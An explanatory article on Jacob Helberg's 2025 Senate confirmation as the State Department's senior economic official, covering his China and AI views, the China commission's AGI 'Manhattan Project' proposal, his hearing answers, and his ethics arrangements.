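# Jacob Helberg's Senate confirmation as Under Secretary of State for Economic Growth, and his technology diplomacy since

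## What was the post, and what had Helberg argued about China and AI?

Jacob Helberg, an American technology adviser and author, became the State Department's senior economic official after the Senate confirmed him on 7 October 2025, the date given in the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Agreement Compliance Certification*. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations had questioned him in June. Since his confirmation, he has led US diplomacy on artificial intelligence (AI) supply chains, mainly through the Pax Silica coalition.

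### The post and the steps to it

Helberg was nominated to be Under Secretary of State for Economic Growth, Energy, and the Environment. The holder advises the Secretary of State on international economic policy and supervises bureaus that deal with technology, energy resources, global food security and the environment, according to NTL Consulting's *Jacob Helberg Top State Department Economic Policy Official 12-18-24* (2024). Inside the department, these bureaus and their offices are called "the E family", after the letter that stands for the Under Secretary's office.

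The group of bureaus under the post was changing while the Senate considered Helberg. On the morning of the hearing, Schonhardt (2025) reported in *Meet Trump's energy pitchman* that the bureau for oceans, environment and science had lost its climate work. The department also planned to close its energy bureau and was moving some of the staff, mostly those working on supply chains and critical minerals, into the Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs. The department's digital policy bureau joined the group too. The post's title has since changed along with its duties, and the Milken Institute's biography, *Jacob Helberg*, uses the shorter "Undersecretary of State for Economic Affairs".

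The Under Secretary has more influence than legal power. He can negotiate with foreign governments, bring companies and allies together, and press the State Department's case inside the administration. He cannot, for example, change the export controls on advanced chips, which the Commerce Department writes. When President Donald Trump announced his choice, he said that Helberg would guide policy on economic statecraft, which means using trade, investment, sanctions and supply chains to serve foreign policy.

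Trump announced Helberg as his nominee on 10 December 2024, according to *Jacob Helberg* in Kris Yotam's wiki. The announcement had no legal effect, as the President must send the Senate a formal nomination. Trump sent Helberg's, numbered PN12-21, in January 2025. The Senate refers a nomination to a committee, and the nominee discloses his finances and signs an ethics agreement on which assets to sell and when to recuse himself. The committee then holds a public hearing, sends written questions afterwards, and votes on whether to pass the nomination to the full Senate, which confirms by simple majority.

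### From Google to Washington

Early in his career, Helberg was on the founding team of GeoQuant, which forecasts geopolitical risk, and from 2016 to 2020 he led Google's internal policy work against foreign interference in its products, according to the biography that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published when he was a member.

His book *The Wires of War*, which Simon & Schuster published in October 2021, grew out of his work at Google. In it, Helberg argues that autocracies and democracies are already fighting a technological conflict short of open war, on two fronts. The "front end" is the software people use to get news and talk to each other. Russia opened this front by interfering in elections online, and China and Iran followed. The "back end" is the internet's physical equipment: phones, cables, satellites and mobile networks. China is the main opponent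 there, and Helberg considers this front more serious because whoever builds and runs the equipment may be able to watch, alter or cut off whatever travels over it. He concludes that Washington and Silicon Valley must work as partners, because technology companies cannot defend either front alone and the government lacks their skills. He also thinks the United States needs what Meridian's *The Honorable Jacob Helberg* calls a "far more muscular" strategy against Chinese dominance of strategic technologies.

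The step from software to hardware matters most for Helberg's later job. If control of equipment decides the contest, then factories, minerals and chip supply become security matters, and they concern an economic diplomat as much as a general. The call for partnership can be read more sceptically, since the companies that would become the government's partners also sell to it. Helberg advised Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, from 2023 to 2025. Those dates come from the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a detailed but hostile profile by a watchdog group.

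Helberg put the idea of partnership into practice by co-founding the Hill and Valley Forum in 2023, an annual meeting of members of Congress, technology executives and defence companies. Palantir is among its sponsors. At his confirmation hearing, he called the forum a "superhighway for bipartisan, bicoastal partnership" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Nominations*, 2025). According to the Revolving Door Project, Helberg himself went from raising money for Pete Buttigieg's Democratic presidential campaign in the 2020 election cycle to giving $1 million to MAGA Inc., a group backing Trump, in the 2024 cycle.

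Helberg's best-known success before his nomination was the campaign over TikTok. The app's owner, ByteDance, is Chinese, so TikTok was an example of the front-end danger the book describes. Starting with a dinner in Washington in 2022, Helberg brought legislators together with technology investors and executives, and he continued through 2023 and 2024. In April 2024 President Joe Biden signed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US operations or face a ban. That same month, Helberg co-signed a full-page newspaper advertisement that called the app a Chinese "weapon of war". It is hard to know how many votes the dinners changed. The Revolving Door Project credits Helberg with building support for the bill, but it has its own reasons to exaggerate his influence.

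Helberg wanted fewer domestic rules for AI. In an essay for *The Republic*, a journal of the Palantir Foundation, he argued that federal law should override state AI laws, and he criticised California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required large developers to test their models for safety. The Revolving Door Project reports that he and associates drafted an order in 2024 to undo Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office, but that alone does not show that he used Helberg's draft.

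### The China commission

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the China commission) gave Helberg an official platform. Congress created it in October 2000. The commission describes its mandate as monitoring and investigating what trade and economic ties with China mean for US national security, reporting every year, and recommending laws or administrative action. Each party's leader in each chamber of Congress appoints three of its twelve members to renewable two-year terms. The commission can hold hearings, travel and receive classified briefings, but it cannot pass laws, fund programmes or give orders to agencies. Senator Bill Hagerty was therefore generous when he told the Foreign Relations Committee that Helberg's work there "has driven U.S. policy" (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty Introduces Trump's Nominees Andy Puzder, Jacob Helberg*, 2025).

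Kevin McCarthy, a Republican congressman from California, appointed Helberg to the commission in 2022 for a term that ran to 31 December 2024. The commission's biography lists McCarthy as House Speaker, but he was still House Republican Leader in late 2022, and the Congressional Record (2023) shows his party nominating him for Speaker on 6 January 2023. If the commission has the year right, Helberg must therefore have held one of the seats filled by the House minority leader. Some accounts date his service from 2023, probably because a two-year term ending in December 2024 would have begun that January.

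On 1 February 2024 Helberg and fellow commissioner Michael Wessel co-chaired the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's main technology hearing of the year. The transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), includes an opening statement from Helberg. Written testimony from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, covered Chinese investment in AI, the institutions behind its commercial development, and Beijing's rules for it. The Revolving Door Project lists a hearing on "Risks of Chinese Technology in U.S." that Helberg also co-chaired. None of the six hearings the commission held for its 2024 report has that name, so this may be an earlier session or another label for the February one.

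### The proposal for a race to AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress* on 19 November 2024, and all twelve members voted for it. The commissioners marked ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important. The first concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.

The full argument, so far as there is one, is in the technology chapter, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Congress should "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program", the commissioners wrote, after the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The programme's purpose would be "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. They asked Congress for two specific measures:

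- The executive branch should get broad authority to sign contracts lasting several years, with money for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, at a pace that fits "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership".
- The Secretary of Defense should give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the system that ranks defence orders, so that suppliers must fill these orders ahead of others.

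That is closer to a procurement plan than to a secret laboratory. The commissioners did not specify a budget, a date or an agency to run the programme, and they set no conditions about safety or keeping control of the resulting systems.

Their reason was that whichever country leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power and collect economic benefits for decades. Their comparison of the two countries on AI mostly favoured the United States, which led in advanced chips, total computing power, cloud services and models. One estimate in the chapter put Chinese firms about five years behind in mass production of the most advanced logic chips. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, had said in April 2024 that Chinese firms trailed American ones in AI by at least two years, though by June some analysts rated the best models from Baidu and Zhipu level with OpenAI's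 GPT-4 on certain measures. The commissioners also pointed to Chinese strengths. China's share of the world's top 2 per cent of AI researchers had risen from under 3 per cent in 2019 to 12 per cent in 2022, while the American share had fallen from 65 to 57 per cent. State-led investment in Chinese chipmaking had passed $150 billion since 2014. The Chinese military was also buying AI, which accounted for 119 of almost 2,000 contracts in a 2020 sample, most often for autonomous vehicles.

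All this supports the view that China is a serious competitor in AI and wants to lead, but it does not show that China has a programme to build AGI. The commissioners' account of Chinese chips, computing power, models and data does not discuss AGI. The Chinese plan they describe is a 2017 strategy from the State Council (China's cabinet), which aims for leadership in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030.

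Helberg supplied the missing claim himself, telling Reuters on the day of publication that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take the Chinese seriously (Martina and Tong, 2024). He argued that the countries quickest to take advantage of fast-moving technology have often gained power at the expense of others, and he made much the same point in his Senate testimony seven months later. His one practical example, reported in Tong's shorter version of the Reuters story, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, was energy. He said it was a bottleneck for training large models, and that faster permits for data centres might show how government and industry could speed things up together. The example does little to support the claim that China is racing towards AGI, since a country could want faster permits without believing in such a race.

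Michael Kuiken, another commissioner, told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the programme to his colleagues, so the idea was not Helberg's, or at least not his alone. Helberg voted for it with the other eleven commissioners and defended it in public. The sentence about a Chinese race is his own, not the commission's.

### The objections and what the commissioners answered

The journalist Garrison Lovely read the report on the day it came out and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the recommendations. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he concluded that it contained no evidence for Helberg's claim. He asked Helberg for comment and got no reply. Lovely also found errors, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3", and noted that the report defines AGI by two different thresholds, as both "as good as or better than" people and able to surpass the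 sharpest minds at every task. The wrong product names are embarrassing but prove little. The double definition is a real defect, because Congress could not use it to tell when the programme had succeeded.

Lovely did not claim that China was not racing, and his own positive evidence was weak. He relied on the 2017 strategy, whose targets for the size of the AI industry look like ordinary growth, but a 2017 document is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders wanted after ChatGPT. The commission had received classified briefings and puts some of its findings in a classified annex, so the evidence may have been there. But there was no hint of it in the published recommendation or in Helberg's remarks to Reuters, and a request for a national programme on this scale ought to rest on evidence that Congress and the public can examine.

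Better evidence came in 2026, when Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reported that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI and aims to spread AI through the economy. The March 2026 five-year plan has a cautious line about exploring paths to general AI. The state had made no concerted move to pool computing power, which a serious national attempt at AGI would need. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba had all spoken of pursuing AGI, on far smaller budgets than their American rivals. Helberg's sentence is defensible if "China" means some Chinese firms. However, a Manhattan Project is a response to a rival government, and the public evidence that the Chinese government is racing toward AGI remains weak.

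Kuiken's defence does not depend on such evidence. In February 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised American observers with a strong model, he told Axios that the United States should assume China's progress could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. This precautionary argument is stronger than Helberg's, because uncertainty about Chinese intentions supports it. Asked about the fear that people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken granted that there were "definitely risks along the way" but said he would still rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, worried more about complacency.

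Neither of them addressed the possibility that the programme itself might start the race. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whose comment Lovely reprinted, asked what the United States would do after winning by a year or two. Other countries would then know that AGI was possible and would have every reason to build it, by theft or imitation if necessary. Washington would have to choose between sabotaging them, striking a bargain and simply enjoying a short lead, and the commissioners had not said which. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want the United States to stay ahead, shared the worry. They warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an open bid for dominance would provoke countermeasures from rivals. Novus ASI's *The New Oppenheimer Era* called the warning notable because Schmidt, a former head of Google, had long urged aggressive competition with China.

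If precaution is the only justification for the programme, this objection seriously weakens the case for it, because the programme would make the danger it is meant to guard against more likely. If China is already racing in secret, the objection is much weaker. Much therefore depends on whether the claim Helberg made to Reuters, which he did not document, is true.

Transformer found that officials in the administration he joined were divided over AGI and had not settled on his view. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, said that the United States would win if the world ran on American technology rather than China's. By that definition, the country wins by selling chips, software and standards abroad and keeping their supply lines out of Chinese hands, which is work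 for the State Department's economic bureaus.

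## What did the committee ask Helberg, and what did he commit to?

Helberg appeared before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 10 June 2025, on a panel with four other nominees. Andrew Puzder was nominated for ambassador to the European Union, Howard Brodie for ambassador to Finland, Paul Kapur for the State Department's South Asia post, and Benjamin Black for head of the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which invests in projects abroad. The session ran from 10:03 to 11:44, and introductions and opening statements took up a good part of it. Each senator then had five minutes to question all five nominees. Eight senators asked questions, and six of them put at least one to Helberg. Jacky Rosen, a Democrat from Nevada, told him she had "a lot of questions" for him but time for only one.

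Two Republican friends introduced Helberg. Rick Scott of Florida praised his knowledge of everything "from semiconductors to critical minerals", and Bill Hagerty of Tennessee recalled telling him that his nomination was probably very unwelcome news in Beijing.

### The argument of the opening statement

In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jacob S. Helberg* (2025), Helberg argued that the world economy is at the start of a new "Great Divergence", the name economic historians give to the period when industrialising Western countries pulled away from the rest of the world. He said countries that harness AI are already "economically leaping ahead of others". The United States intends to lead them, he said, but decades of globalisation have left it dependent on a technology supply chain that its adversaries can disrupt. Securing that chain would be the State Department's "overarching framework"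 for economic statecraft.

Helberg began by claiming that AI is already separating rich countries from poor ones, but he gave no figures or examples. The end of his argument is stronger and does not really depend on that claim, because a country that buys its magnets from a rival has a problem whether or not AI transforms its economy.

He promised three lines of work:

- With the DFC and other departments, he would build a secure technology supply chain around "flagship projects".
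- With the Commerce and Treasury departments, he would help steer foreign investment into American industry and infrastructure. His examples were the Arizona expansion of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker; the "Lithium Loop" in Nevada, which extracts and processes minerals; and a project to export liquefied natural gas (LNG) from Alaska.
- With the US Trade Representative, he would open foreign markets to American companies, promote exports of oil, gas and nuclear energy, and oppose unfair practices by Chinese state-backed firms in third countries.

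The first two lines of work can conflict. A supply chain shared among allies needs some factories in allied countries, while the second line of work brings factories to the United States. Several of the written questions he later received were about some form of this conflict.

### Technology and energy in the oral questions

Under the State Department's reorganisation plan, at least three more offices would report to Helberg, including those for global health security and for cyberspace and digital policy. Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, the committee's senior Democrat, asked how he would keep their expertise. Helberg replied that as a private citizen he did not know the details of the cuts, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted to bring the department back to the centre of foreign policy. Shaheen said she was not asking about staffing and tried again. He then said that economic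 security and economic statecraft would guide the bureaus, so "energy and technology will very much be a part of that", but that he had not seen a definitive organisation chart. That was a fair reason not to discuss reporting lines, but he could have said what he wanted the digital policy bureau to do without seeing a chart.

Rosen asked only how Helberg would keep the American lead in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. He answered that the country's "innovation ecosystem" depends on "very brittle supply chains", and that securing them would give American companies what they need to expand data centres and get advanced chips. This extends the back-end argument of his book to minerals. He said nothing specific about biotechnology or quantum computing, and little about research funding, skilled immigration or the other things that might decide a lead in biotechnology.

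The most detailed exchanges on AI were about electricity. Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, had recently run a tabletop exercise with the Democrat Chris Coons in which China cut off Taiwan's energy imports. He asked how Helberg would make the United States a reliable energy supplier to its allies in the region. Helberg said that demand in countries such as India and Japan would rise as they built the large computing clusters that AI requires, and that American exports could meet this demand and help India stop buying Russian energy. He wanted the United States to get more than the current 20 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, to free up gas for export.

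John Barrasso, a Republican from Wyoming, asked how the department could support American oil, gas and coal producers. Helberg replied that US electricity supply had been flat since about 2008 and would have to grow if the country wanted more factories and more computing. He said the department could find foreign buyers for American energy and bring foreign money into projects like the Alaskan project.

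Under the approach Helberg described, both American data centres and Asian allies would draw on American energy. That depends on new nuclear generation coming online in time, and nobody asked him when he expected it to.

Ricketts also asked what Helberg's bureaus would do to keep Taiwan supplied during a blockade. Helberg called this primarily a military matter outside his purview. Ricketts replied that Helberg's purview might include storing more energy on the island and helping Taiwan keep open a nuclear plant it was thinking of closing. On Russia, Helberg promised Coons that existing sanctions would have "the highest levels of enforceability". Export Compliance Daily reported the pledge in *State Department Nominee Pledges to Strictly Enforce Russia Sanctions*.

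### The dependence figures

Scott asked Helberg to name the biggest threat to the United States or its allies. Helberg answered "our industrial over reliance on Communist China". Without citing sources, he supported this by saying that the United States is 90 per cent reliant on Taiwan for semiconductors, 90 per cent reliant on China for rare earth minerals, and 70 per cent reliant on China for the production of mobile phones, tablets and drones.

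The semiconductor figure is right only for the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes more than 90 per cent of those, according to the International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*, but takes a little over 60 per cent of the revenue of foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. *Taiwan*, a staff briefing for the US International Trade Commission (Jones and Krulikowski 2024), puts the island's share at 92 per cent of capacity for the most advanced chips and roughly 21 per cent of capacity for all chips. These are shares of world production, not of American purchases. The error matters little for AI, since Nvidia and other designers of AI processors rely heavily on TSMC's most advanced production. But the figure measures reliance on a partner that China threatens, not reliance on China itself, and the two call for different diplomacy.

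Helberg seems to have mistaken China's share of world processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, for America's dependence on China. China mines about 60 per cent of the world's rare earths, processes about 90 per cent and makes about 94 per cent of the magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* (2026). American dependence was lower. In *Rare Earths*, the official data sheet current at the time of the hearing, Cordier (2025) estimated that net imports met 80 per cent of US consumption of rare earth compounds and metals in 2024, and that China had supplied 70 per cent of imports from 2020 to 2023. Multiplying the two puts dependence on China at 56 per cent, which is also the estimate in the US Geological Survey's chart *Minerals with Net Import Reliance on China*.

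That lower number understates American dependence on China, though, because some of the material the United States buys from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia originates in China, and a good deal more arrives as magnets inside finished goods. Dependence also varies by element. Chinese imports met an estimated 93 per cent of American consumption of yttrium, one of the seven elements on which China announced export controls in 2025. Helberg told both Rosen and Scott that the controls were already hurting carmakers. *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise describes "rapid disruptions" to allied defence and industrial supply chains. So 90 per cent is too high as an average but about right for some of the materials China restricted.

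The figure for devices is the hardest to check because it combines drones, phones and tablets. It is close for drones, since the Commerce Department put China's share of the consumer market at 75 per cent or more, as the National Law Review (2025) reported. There is no equally direct official figure for phones and tablets. Counterpoint Research found that China supplied 23 per cent of US imports in the tariff category that covers smartphones, televisions and most other electronics in the first quarter of 2025, and 10 per cent a year later. That category is much too broad to refute a claim about phones, but the speed of the fall suggests that importers can move some kinds of production out of China fairly quickly. A single list of percentages therefore does not show how much these dependences differ.

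### The written answers

Senators had until the close of business the next day to send questions for the record. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed Helberg's answers to 35 of them, from six senators. Nine of the 35 were about global health programmes, and only one mentioned AI by name.

Five of these answers contain the phrase "responsible stewardship of taxpayer dollars", which suggests that department staff did much of the drafting. The answers are better evidence of what the administration was willing to put in writing than of what Helberg himself thought.

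Helberg made few firm commitments. He told Shaheen that he would support the appointment of a head for the Office of Sanctions Coordination, which the law already required. James Risch, the Republican chairman, asked for a security review of whether to end the US-China Science and Technology Agreement, a framework for joint research that the Biden administration had extended at the end of 2024. Helberg promised that the department would take "a thorough look" at it. He listed the dangers of scientific cooperation with China, including theft of intellectual property, research with military uses and a lack of shared data, but did not say whether he would end the agreement. His most detailed commitment was to Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey. Helberg said he would recommend a programme like Prosper Africa, which connects American companies with African markets, and that he wanted the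 Bureau of African Affairs to run it.

**General aims.** All of Helberg's answers on technology fall into this category. Booker asked how the Under Secretary should help shape global norms for the use of AI. Helberg replied that the United States must shape them so that American AI "continues to be the gold standard worldwide". He said he would promote a "pro-innovation approach" and resist efforts by China and others to centralise government control over how AI is developed and used. He also hoped to build on the first Trump administration's support for the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies.

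Helberg's answer was more about whose technology should prevail than about what the norms should contain. It had some substance because it referred to the OECD's 2019 principles, which call for AI systems to be transparent, accountable, secure and safe, but he did not say which of those principles he cared about. He also did not explain how his objection to centralised control fitted with the China commission's proposal for a national AGI programme, which he had voted for seven months earlier. The two are compatible if the government pays private companies and leaves them in charge, but a programme on that scale would give any government considerable control.

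Booker also asked for "specific steps" to protect democratic values from technologies that can erode them. Helberg answered in general terms, proposing partnerships to promote American technology and a "vision" for governing technology that would deter censorship and unlawful surveillance.

Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, got slightly more when he asked about digital authoritarianism, governments' use of technology to censor and control people. Helberg said it was most severe in China and committed to countering its export. He named the Federal Communications Commission and the Commerce and Treasury departments as partners, and said the State Department should lead. He also promised to oppose attempts to "dictate to our companies what they can and cannot host", from China "or any other nation". That wording is broad enough to cover democracies that regulate online platforms. Mike Lee,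 a Republican from Utah, had just sent Puzder several questions attacking the EU's Digital Services Act as censorship of Americans. Helberg did not mention the act, but European officials could reasonably have connected his answer to it.

On Taiwan, Schatz asked how Helberg weighed deterring a catastrophic war against attracting advanced manufacturing to the United States. The worry behind such questions is that other countries have a reason to defend Taiwan because the world needs its chips, and that this reason weakens as production moves to places like Arizona. Helberg answered, "This is not an either/or choice." He said Taiwanese investment in the United States makes both economies stronger and less exposed to coercion, and that the jobs it creates show Americans the value of the relationship.

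His own remarks at the hearing make this harder to accept. He had told Ricketts that economic integration would be a "substantial factor" in decisions on "whether and how to support Taiwan" in a conflict. If so, the kind of integration matters. A TSMC factory in the United States ties the two economies together, but it also gives the United States a supply of chips that would survive the loss of Taiwan. Helberg may be right that the first effect is larger, but he gave no argument for it and did not address the second.

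Shaheen asked how he would persuade allies to side with the United States against China when many of them regarded American trade policy as coercive. She noted that South Korea, Japan and China had just held their first economic dialogue in five years. Helberg replied that allies knew China's trade practices threatened their industries too. He said he would coordinate with them more closely, reduce dependence on China and strengthen the screening of investment in both directions. He did not use the word "tariff." Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, had made the same objection to Puzder during the hearing, asking how Washington could tell Europeans to avoid China while it was going to "whack" them with tariffs. The objection is a serious one for Helberg's whole programme, because a secure supply chain needs partners who trust the United States to keep trading with them. Shared fear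 of China may hold such a group together, but Helberg did not explain to the committee why it would be enough.

Helberg deferred to the administration most often on questions about money and staff. Schatz asked whether he would keep technical experts from the energy bureau and the climate office, and he replied that the department would continue to "prioritize and protect U.S. interests". Asked how he would find the staff to secure mineral supply chains during the cuts, he said he would work to keep the subject a priority. On sanctions against Syria, he pledged to carry out the President's agenda. On global health, he mostly said he understood that the administration was reviewing its programmes. Nominees commonly answer like this, since they do not yet work for the department and cannot promise its budget. But the mineral question concerned the first thing he had promised to do, and his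 answer did not tell senators whether he would have the staff to do it.

### What nobody asked

Nobody mentioned AGI or TikTok in the oral exchanges or the written answers. Helberg cited his work on the China commission as a qualification, but no senator mentioned the commission's leading recommendation or asked for evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Nobody raised the safety of advanced AI, either as a danger to manage at home or as a subject for talks with Beijing.

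The crowded panel explains part of this, but the written questions had no five-minute limit, and senators used them to ask about geothermal energy and unpaid bills in Panama. The more likely reason is that they saw Helberg as a nominee for trade, energy and minerals, and saw AI as one use for minerals and energy. He had described the job in much the same way.

American controls on chip exports to China did not come up either. The export controls Helberg spoke of were China's, on rare earths. Senators may have thought him the wrong person to ask about the American rules because the Commerce Department writes them, although he would be negotiating with the countries that make the chips and the machines for producing them. According to Ramirez Uribe's report for PBS, Ricketts later asked Secretary of State Rubio, at another hearing of the committee, whether controls on chipmaking equipment were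 critical to keeping the American advantage over China, and Rubio agreed.

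## How were his technology investments handled, and how did the Senate vote?

Helberg signed his ethics agreement on 5 May 2025, five weeks before the hearing. He promised to sell some of his investments and to stand aside from official matters that would affect the ones he kept.

### What he would sell and what he would keep

The best-documented sale is of his shares in Palantir, whose chief executive he had advised. According to the Revolving Door Project, Helberg's 2025 financial disclosure listed the shares at $100,001 to $250,000, and he agreed to sell them within 90 days of his confirmation.

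Helberg planned to keep many other investments. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Palantir Adviser to Keep SpaceX, OpenAI Stakes in Trump Role* (2025) listed stakes in OpenAI, the defence company Anduril and three companies run by Elon Musk: SpaceX, the Boring Company and Neuralink. Shaw's *Tech Insider Helberg Poised to Shape U.S. Foreign Policy While Retaining Tech* (2025) added the payments company Stripe and firms working on drones, quantum computing, fusion energy and firearms.

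Bloomberg Law wrote that Helberg was keeping investments in "dozens" of companies, while Shaw wrote "hundreds". The Revolving Door Project counted 1,614 entries under "other assets and income" in his disclosure, worth between $112 million and more than $426 million in total. The entries do not correspond one-to-one to companies, because one entry can be a venture fund with stakes in many companies, and several entries can concern the same company. The list also includes assets Helberg was about to sell, so he did not necessarily keep the Nvidia or Microsoft shares on it. The total is imprecise because officials report values in ranges, and it may include his spouse's assets, which he also had to report. "Hundreds" is plausible if it includes companies held through funds, and "dozens" may be right for the larger direct stakes.

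Much of the portfolio comes from venture capital. Helberg's husband, Keith Rabois, is a managing director at Khosla Ventures and was previously a partner at Founders Fund. The Revolving Door Project reports that Helberg kept interests in both firms, which have invested in OpenAI and many other technology companies.

### What the conflict-of-interest law requires

The main legal safeguard is 18 U.S.C. 208, a criminal statute that bars an executive branch official from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if he knows it would directly and predictably affect his financial interests. Nominees restate this duty in a letter to their department's ethics lawyers. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Undertakings* (2025), a letter from a nominee for ambassador to Romania, contains the State Department's usual wording.

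An official must consider his own investments and also the interests of his spouse, minor children, any general partner, any organisation he serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee, and anyone with whom he is discussing a future job. Rabois's stakes therefore restrict Helberg as much as his own do.

A "particular matter" focuses on specific people or companies, or on a distinct and identifiable class of them. Contracts, loans and licences qualify, and a rule for a single industry can too, but broad policy that affects a large and varied group does not.

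When a matter qualifies, the official must recuse himself unless he has sold the asset, an exemption applies or he has a waiver. The regulations exempt diversified mutual funds and small holdings of publicly traded shares, but the small-holdings exemption does not cover shares in private companies, which OpenAI, SpaceX and Anduril all were in 2025. To grant a waiver, the official responsible for the appointment must find in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the appointee's work.

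Whether Helberg must recuse himself depends heavily on the definition. If the State Department wanted him to urge an allied government to choose SpaceX as its satellite operator, he would have to recuse himself or get a waiver, because the contract would directly affect a company in which he has a stake. If a dozen governments were negotiating a declaration on secure supply chains that covered mining, shipping, electricity, chips and data centres, he could probably take part, because it would be aimed at a large and varied group. That would be so even if the declaration later helped many companies in his portfolio. If the same governments then drew up a loan programme for launch companies alone, he would probably have to recuse himself again.

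The distinction matters for Pax Silica, because a coalition of this kind can produce both general declarations and particular deals.

### What the committee asked about it

In her opening remarks to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Jeanne Shaheen said Helberg's ethics agreement listed space technology, renewable energy and AI as sectors where he might have conflicts of interest. She asked how he could counter China's influence if he had to recuse himself or avoid meetings on those subjects.

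She worried that Helberg would be absent from the work, not that he would profit from it. Her concern was reasonable, though he would not have to avoid a whole sector because it might create conflicts. He could work on broad AI policy and stay out of decisions about OpenAI. Policies aimed at AI developers as a class are harder cases, and a clear answer from him about those would have been useful.

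Shaheen spent her own question time on the department's reorganisation. Chris Coons later asked Helberg to commit to recusing himself where necessary, and Helberg agreed in general terms. No senator asked which companies he expected to present conflicts or who would handle matters from which he was recused. None of the printed written questions address the subject.

Helberg had given them grounds for criticism when he told the committee that his experience as an investor, among other things, had prepared him "to deploy American industry as a diplomatic instrument". An official who does that has to choose which companies to promote, and Helberg had stakes in many of the companies he could choose from.

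### The critics' case and the compliance certificate

Shaw complained that Helberg would shape economic and technology diplomacy while he and Rabois owned stakes in companies that could benefit from it. He also wrote that the hearing had included no substantial discussion of the conflicts. That is fair, although Shaheen and Coons did raise them.

The defence is that Helberg followed the normal procedure by disclosing the assets, agreeing terms with government ethics lawyers and making the agreement public before senators questioned him. Selling his own shares would not have removed every conflict, because his husband's work would keep creating new ones. The Revolving Door Project, in a hostile profile published ten months after his confirmation, does not accuse him of breaking the conflict-of-interest law.

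This answers the charge of illegality but not most of Shaw's objection. The ethics lawyers' job was to check that the arrangement was legal, and the law lets an official work on broad policies that may raise the value of his investments. Recusal doesn't prevent that kind of benefit. Selling more of the portfolio would have reduced it, but it would also have made the post less attractive to people with industry experience.

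The compliance certificate that Helberg signed in late 2025, which the U.S. Office of Government Ethics has published, is the best evidence of what he did next. He certified that he had:

- resigned from the outside positions covered by the agreement before taking office, and closed the business of his firm, Outbuild Consulting;
- completed the promised sales on time and reported them, after standing aside from matters affecting those assets until he had sold them;
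- continued to recuse himself under section 208, and from particular matters involving his husband's employer or anyone he had worked for in the previous year;
- received no waivers or special authorisations.

The last item matters most because, without a waiver, Helberg had no special permission to work on a deal that would directly affect OpenAI or SpaceX while he or Rabois had a stake in the company. The restriction on former employers is weaker because it lasts only a year. For Palantir, it should have expired by late 2026, and he had also sold his shares in the company by then.

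The certificate is Helberg's own statement, though lying in it would be a crime. It does not list the companies he kept or the matters he avoided. An outsider can confirm that he accepted the restrictions, but cannot tell how often they kept him out of a decision, which Shaheen had wanted to know.

### Why the committee voted twice

The committee first voted on Helberg on 18 June 2025, at a meeting that dealt with ten nominees in thirteen minutes. The chairman, James Risch, and Shaheen had agreed to decide most of them by voice vote, in which senators call out "aye" or "no" together and the clerk does not count the votes. The transcript of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Business Meeting* (2025) contains no debate on Helberg. Five Democrats asked to be recorded as opposing him: Chris Murphy, Jeff Merkley, Brian Schatz, Chris Van Hollen and Tammy Duckworth. The same five opposed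 all seven nominees decided by voice that morning, so their votes are weak evidence of any objection to Helberg in particular.

His nomination then waited for the full Senate, where the parties were fighting over the pace of confirmations. The Senate could approve several nominees together only if no senator objected. From 2003 to 2012, it confirmed about nine in ten nominees without a roll call, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025). In 2025, it had confirmed none that way by September.

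Republicans responded by changing how the Senate applies its rules. On 8 September Majority Leader John Thune submitted a resolution to let the Senate consider 48 nominees en bloc, as one group with one vote. The presiding officer ruled that ending debate on the resolution required three-fifths of the Senate. On 11 September the majority overturned that ruling, and on 17 September it overturned a similar one about the nominations themselves. Since then, a simple majority has been able to adopt a resolution listing nominees and then confirm them all together. The change does not apply to federal judges or 21 of the most senior executive posts, including cabinet secretaries, but it does apply to under secretaries.

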